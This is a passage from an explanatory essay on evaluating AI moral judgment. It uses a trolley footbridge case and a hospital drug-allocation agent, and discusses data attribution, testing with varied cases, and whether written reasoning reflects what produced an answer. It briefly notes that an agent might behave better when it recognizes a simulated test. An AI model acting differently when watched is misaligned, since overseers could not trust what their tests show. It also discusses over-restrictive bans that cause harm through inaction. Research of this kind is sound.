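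Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested in *Under the Influence* whether these estimates identify the right examples. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a grammatical pattern or a fact, so they knew which behaviour depended on those sentences. Then they checked how many of the ten sentences with the highest estimated influence contained the relevant pattern or fact. With the best method, the share was as high as 86 per cent for one pattern but only 30 per cent for another, "binding reflexives" such as "The boy hurt himself". Keyword search found sentences with binding reflexives every time. For facts, the best method's share was at most 35 per cent.

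Many of the other sentences were still indirectly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". Removing the sentences that supported a fact reduced accuracy on such facts by only 3 or 4 percentage points. A model can therefore learn something that no example states directly, and a moral disposition may well be harder to trace than a fact.

For two of the four patterns, the method worked only when Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted each example's influence on a nearly identical wrong sentence. Somebody tracing the footbridge verdict could likewise subtract an example's influence on "It is permissible to push him" from its influence on "It is wrong to push him". That should filter out documents that merely mention footbridges. The experiment used models far smaller than current ones and trained each only once, so its success rates may not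 hold for a leading model.

Other evidence also conflicts. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that keyword search beats gradient-based methods in some comparisons and loses in others. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) points out that someone could also try several methods and report the one that supports their claim. An auditor should choose the methods before seeing the results and read the documents those methods find.

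Suppose these searches find thousands of discussions of the footbridge case in the pretraining text and 40 preference comparisons about it. For the hospital case, they find 600 chats in which staff ask how to share out a scarce drug and 2,000 simulated exercises in which an agent fills routine orders. The chats pose the right moral problem, but neither set includes an agent acting during a shortage or an agent that lacks an approval it needs.

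### Who judged them, and by what standard

The 40 comparisons seem more likely to have corrected the model's verdict on pushing than the footbridge discussions, which only trained it to predict what people wrote. But suppose that in 34 of the comparisons both answers gave the same verdict. The judge may have chosen the clearer or more balanced answer, and that choice did nothing to correct the verdict. Only the other six comparisons could have corrected it.

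In the hospital case, suppose people without medical training judged the chats. The hospital could have its own pharmacists judge 50 of the same comparisons, without seeing the original choices, and count the disagreements. The count would miss any mistakes that both groups made.

A program graded the 2,000 exercises and gave a reward whenever an order arrived on time. By that standard, the right response to an order from intensive care is to fill it. The agent's decision at 2 a.m. may therefore reflect a judgment about which patient needs the drug more, or only a habit of filling the latest order. Reading more training data won't show which, because both would earn full marks on every exercise.

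### Varying the case

Comparing two versions of a case that differ in a single detail can settle whether a verdict can be trusted. Some changes, such as renaming the ward, should make no difference to the verdict. Others should reverse it, and these are most useful when people with different moral views agree that it should reverse.

A pair of cases has to distinguish between the rules the model might be following. In the trolley cases of Ding and colleagues, every model pulled the lever whether one person or four stood on the side track. This fits both a rule of saving the greater number and a rule of always pulling the lever. A version with six people on the side track, more than on the main track, would tell the two rules apart.

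For the student's question, suppose somebody writes 40 different wordings of each of four versions and runs each wording once. The counts are invented.

| Version | What the verdict should do | Answers of "wrong" out of 40 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As usually told | Starting point | 38 | 83–99% |
| A mine cart and a gantry | Hold | 36 | 77–96% |
| A switch opens a trapdoor under the man | Disputed | 21 | 37–67% |
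| The man asks for the push and will only be bruised | Change | 30 | 60–86% |

A count from 40 answers gives only an estimate of how often the model would say "wrong" over many wordings of the same kind. The confidence interval is a range of rates that fit the count reasonably well. If p is the observed share, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96, Wilson's formula for the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

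With 30 answers out of 40, p is 0.75. The interval is centred on 0.73 and extends 0.13 in each direction. If the test were repeated many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

The mine cart made hardly any difference, as it should. The last row is worrying. Nearly everybody would allow a push that saves five lives when the man asks for it and gets only bruises, so the rate should have fallen close to zero, but even the bottom of the interval is 60 per cent. The man's request and the lack of serious injury probably had some effect, because the drop from 38 to 30 is 20 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 36. The overlap between the two rows' own intervals doesn't show that their rates are equal.

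In the trapdoor version nobody touches the man, but his body still stops the trolley. The model judged this to be wrong only about half the time, so its original verdict seems to depend in large part on the push. A student who objects to using the man as a means would object to both versions. The model's verdict on the footbridge matches that student's, but apparently for a different reason, so their verdicts may differ on the next case.

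The intervals account for chance but not for anything the writer of the wordings overlooked. Running one wording 40 times would be worse, since it would reveal little about other wordings. A small number of pairs is also a weak test. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, ten pairs of paraphrased cases. Every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine pairs, but with so few pairs the true rate could differ from the observed rate by about 20 percentage points. Paraphrases also test only whether a verdict stays the same, so a model that always answered "wrong" would get full marks.

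The hospital can run its variants in a simulated copy of the supply system. In one, the patient in intensive care can take a substitute drug and the patient on Ward A can't, so the vials should stay where they are. Suppose the agent keeps them there in 20 of 20 runs when the order mentions these facts (an interval of 84 to 100 per cent), but in 9 of 20 when they appear only in the patients' charts (26 to 66 per cent). The agent then seems to weigh the patients' needs sensibly once it knows them, but it often doesn't check the charts. It could still behave better in these runs than in real use if it recognizes the simulation as a test.

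### When the training data are closed

Somebody who can't search the training data can still start by varying the case. New cases are better than famous ones. Madur notes that the classic dilemmas in the experiment were almost certainly in all five models' training data, which makes it hard to tell a remembered consensus from a reasoned conclusion. A hospital can write cases from its own records, remove the names, and keep the cases off the internet so they don't end up in the next model's training data.

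An outsider has to answer the questions about training from less direct evidence. Asking the model to continue a well-known passage can reveal whether it memorized the text. The developer's published rules give some idea of the standard its judges used. A search of OLMo's open training data shows what people tend to write about drug shortages, and other models have probably been trained on much of the same writing. But the search can't show which answers another developer's judges preferred.

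A developer may be more willing to answer a narrow question than to share its training data. The hospital could ask how many training exercises involved an agent allocating a scarce drug without the required approval, and who scored them. The developer could answer without releasing any exercises, and the hospital could make the purchase conditional on an answer. If the developer doesn't answer, the hospital would be safer assuming that there were no such exercises and testing the model accordingly. Asking the model is not a reliable substitute, because its account of its training may be inaccurate.

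### Can explicit reasoning replace the missing feedback?

Greene thinks a person who lacks suitable experience can plan from an explicit goal instead of relying on a feeling about the action. In his example of the poisoned rat, no argument could help a rat that eats from habit, but a rat that chose by predicting results could in principle learn that the food is deadly and stop. However, planning takes more steps of reasoning, and each extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

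A model that writes out its reasoning might be able to do the same in cases that no trainer covered. This works only if the written reasoning is good and actually affects the verdict.

*MoReBench* directly tests whether a model's reasoning affects its choice. Experts wrote arguments for both choices in 30 dilemmas. The researchers recorded what each of three models chose after its own reasoning, then replaced that reasoning with an expert's. (The third model is different in the paper's text and its table.) The models changed their original choice about 1 to 10 per cent of the time when the expert argued for it, and 81 to 92 per cent of the time when the expert argued for the opposite choice.

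So the text placed where a model's reasoning would go can greatly affect its verdict. The paper concludes that reasoning is probably faithful in such cases, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. But a model that already leaned towards one choice could write reasoning to suit it, and inserting somebody else's argument doesn't rule this out. Also, if 500 words in favour of the other choice usually reverse a verdict, a bad argument might reverse a good verdict. The dilemmas allowed more than one defensible choice, though, so following a competent argument in them isn't necessarily a fault.

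Madur compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off, across 100 moral cases. Turning reasoning on changed 1 to 9 per cent of verdicts, depending on the model, and changed the ethical theory that the model named as its basis in 9 to 19 per cent of cases. One way to reconcile this with the *MoReBench* result is that reasoning can change a verdict, but a model left to itself usually writes reasoning that supports the verdict it would have given anyway.

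Some of the stability may simply reflect easy cases that gave reasoning little to correct, since all five models already agreed on 79 of the 100 cases without the reasoning mode. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also reasoned very little, averaging 33 tokens compared with 2,639 for Qwen3.5. On the other 21 cases, which included versions of the footbridge, reasoning raised the average number of agreeing pairs of models from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Madur warns that this result would not survive a correction for the number of comparisons in the study. Greater agreement also wouldn't show that the models had become more accurate.

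Even reasoning that affects the answer may leave out other things that affect it. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) looked inside five models and found that concepts with a causal role in an answer didn't always appear in the written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes ways to test the reasoning from outside, such as cutting it short, adding mistakes to it, or paraphrasing it, and checking whether the answer changes. These tests are easiest with open models, since developers of closed ones often show only a summary of the reasoning. The paper also cites a study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though that study used only hints about the user's opinion on exam questions.

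Suppose the reasoning does produce the verdict. In the hospital case, much of it concerns checkable facts, such as when the delivery arrives, how long each patient can wait, and whether a substitute exists. Explicit reasoning about these facts can make up for a good deal of missing feedback, because an agent that never trained on a shortage can still work out that six vials won't cover two patients who need six each. But it can't work out in the same way how much a reservation should count against a more urgent need, because somebody has to supply that standard.

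Reasoning can help much less in the footbridge case, because the story stipulates all the facts. The remaining choice is between goals, such as saving the most lives and never using a person merely as a means. Greene accepts that all moral judgment rests on some basic evaluation, but he prefers evaluations of broad goals, like the claim that happiness is good, to automatic reactions to particular kinds of action. A philosopher who believes in rights could answer that a ban on using people is also a considered principle. A longer chain of reasoning from the model would not settle this disagreement.

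### Choosing a response

The student should give the footbridge verdict very little weight. Only six comparisons could have corrected it, and it mostly stayed the same even when the man asked to be pushed and was in no serious danger. Asking for reasons is a good response, because the student can examine each argument and nobody will get hurt in the meantime. But the student should judge the arguments themselves rather than how wise they sound. Kasat and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which people preferred the moral judgments of language models and were only modestly better than chance at telling which ones a model had written.

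Reasons are less useful to the hospital if nobody is awake to read them. On an ordinary night, the obvious safeguard would be to require a pharmacist's approval. Pharmacists learn the next day how their patients did, so they have had the kind of feedback the agent lacks. Approval is less useful when the approver hasn't had that feedback either. A philosopher who approved the footbridge verdict would add an opinion, perhaps a well-argued one, but no experience of similar cases.

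If nobody is available to approve, the agent should look for a step that it or someone else can still reverse. If one dose takes three vials, it can send three to intensive care and keep three for 6 a.m., so both patients are covered until the delivery arrives. The agent may have missed this because the order asked for six. A partial step isn't always safer, though, because if one dose takes all six vials, splitting them leaves both patients without a full dose.

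In that case the agent has to choose, and the weight its verdict needs depends on the harm at stake. Let q be the chance that the diversion is right, B the harm it prevents if it is right, and C the harm it causes if it is wrong. Diverting has the better expected result when

q × B > (1 − q) × C, or q > C / (B + C)

The agent needs to be right only 20 per cent of the time if a wrong diversion would do a quarter as much harm as a right one prevents, but 75 per cent of the time if it would do three times as much. Somebody who thinks breaking a reservation wrongs the patient, apart from the medical effects, should use a larger C.

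The hospital can estimate q from drills. Suppose pharmacists review 60 simulated nights on which the agent diverted a drug, and agree with 51 of the diversions, or 85 per cent, with an interval from 74 to 92. The whole interval is well above the 20 per cent threshold. With the 75 per cent threshold, the true rate could be just below it, so the hospital would need more drills or a stricter rule. The drills also have to resemble the real case. An agent that did well when every fact was in the order would not deserve the same trust on a night when the decisive fact is in a chart.

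More training is the slowest response, but it is the only one that changes the agent's disposition. The variants suggest training on exercises in which the decisive fact is in the chart, with explanations of why an agent should look there before it moves scarce stock. Some exercises should reward a quick diversion, or the agent may learn to refuse them all. The hospital should then test the new version on cases it left out of training. Meanwhile, it could have the software block any diversion until the agent has opened both patients' charts.

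Accepting the verdict without any of these checks makes sense when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo. If the agent wrongly moves a box of gloves from one ward to another, a nurse can move it back.

### The cost of too much distrust

A hospital could avoid every wrong diversion by forbidding the agent to divert anything without approval. Suppose that on 20 nights a year a patient urgently needs a drug reserved for somebody else, nobody can approve the change, and the agent would divert the drug. If 85 per cent of those diversions would have been right, the ban prevents 3 mistakes and causes 17. B and C again determine whether the ban does more good than harm. If a wrong diversion does three times as much harm as a right one prevents, the ban prevents 9 units of harm and allows 17.

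People may overlook these harms because they come from inaction and are harder to see. If the agent sends a drug to the wrong ward, an investigator can trace the decision in the supply log. But if the agent follows the ban and a patient dies in intensive care, the log shows only that an order was waiting for approval. To learn how much harm its ban does, a hospital also has to review the nights when orders were left waiting.

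The agent should be judged against whatever would happen without it. Its 85 per cent may not be good enough if an experienced pharmacist would otherwise be on duty, but even a fairly unreliable agent could save lives if the vials would otherwise stay in a locked cabinet until morning.

Pharmacists can approve overnight diversions in advance by setting a rule that the agent may divert a reserved drug when it has read both charts, one patient can't safely wait for the delivery, and the other can. Pharmacists have seen what happens to patients when a drug runs out, and they can review each diversion the next morning, find out how both patients did, and change the rule if it produces bad results.
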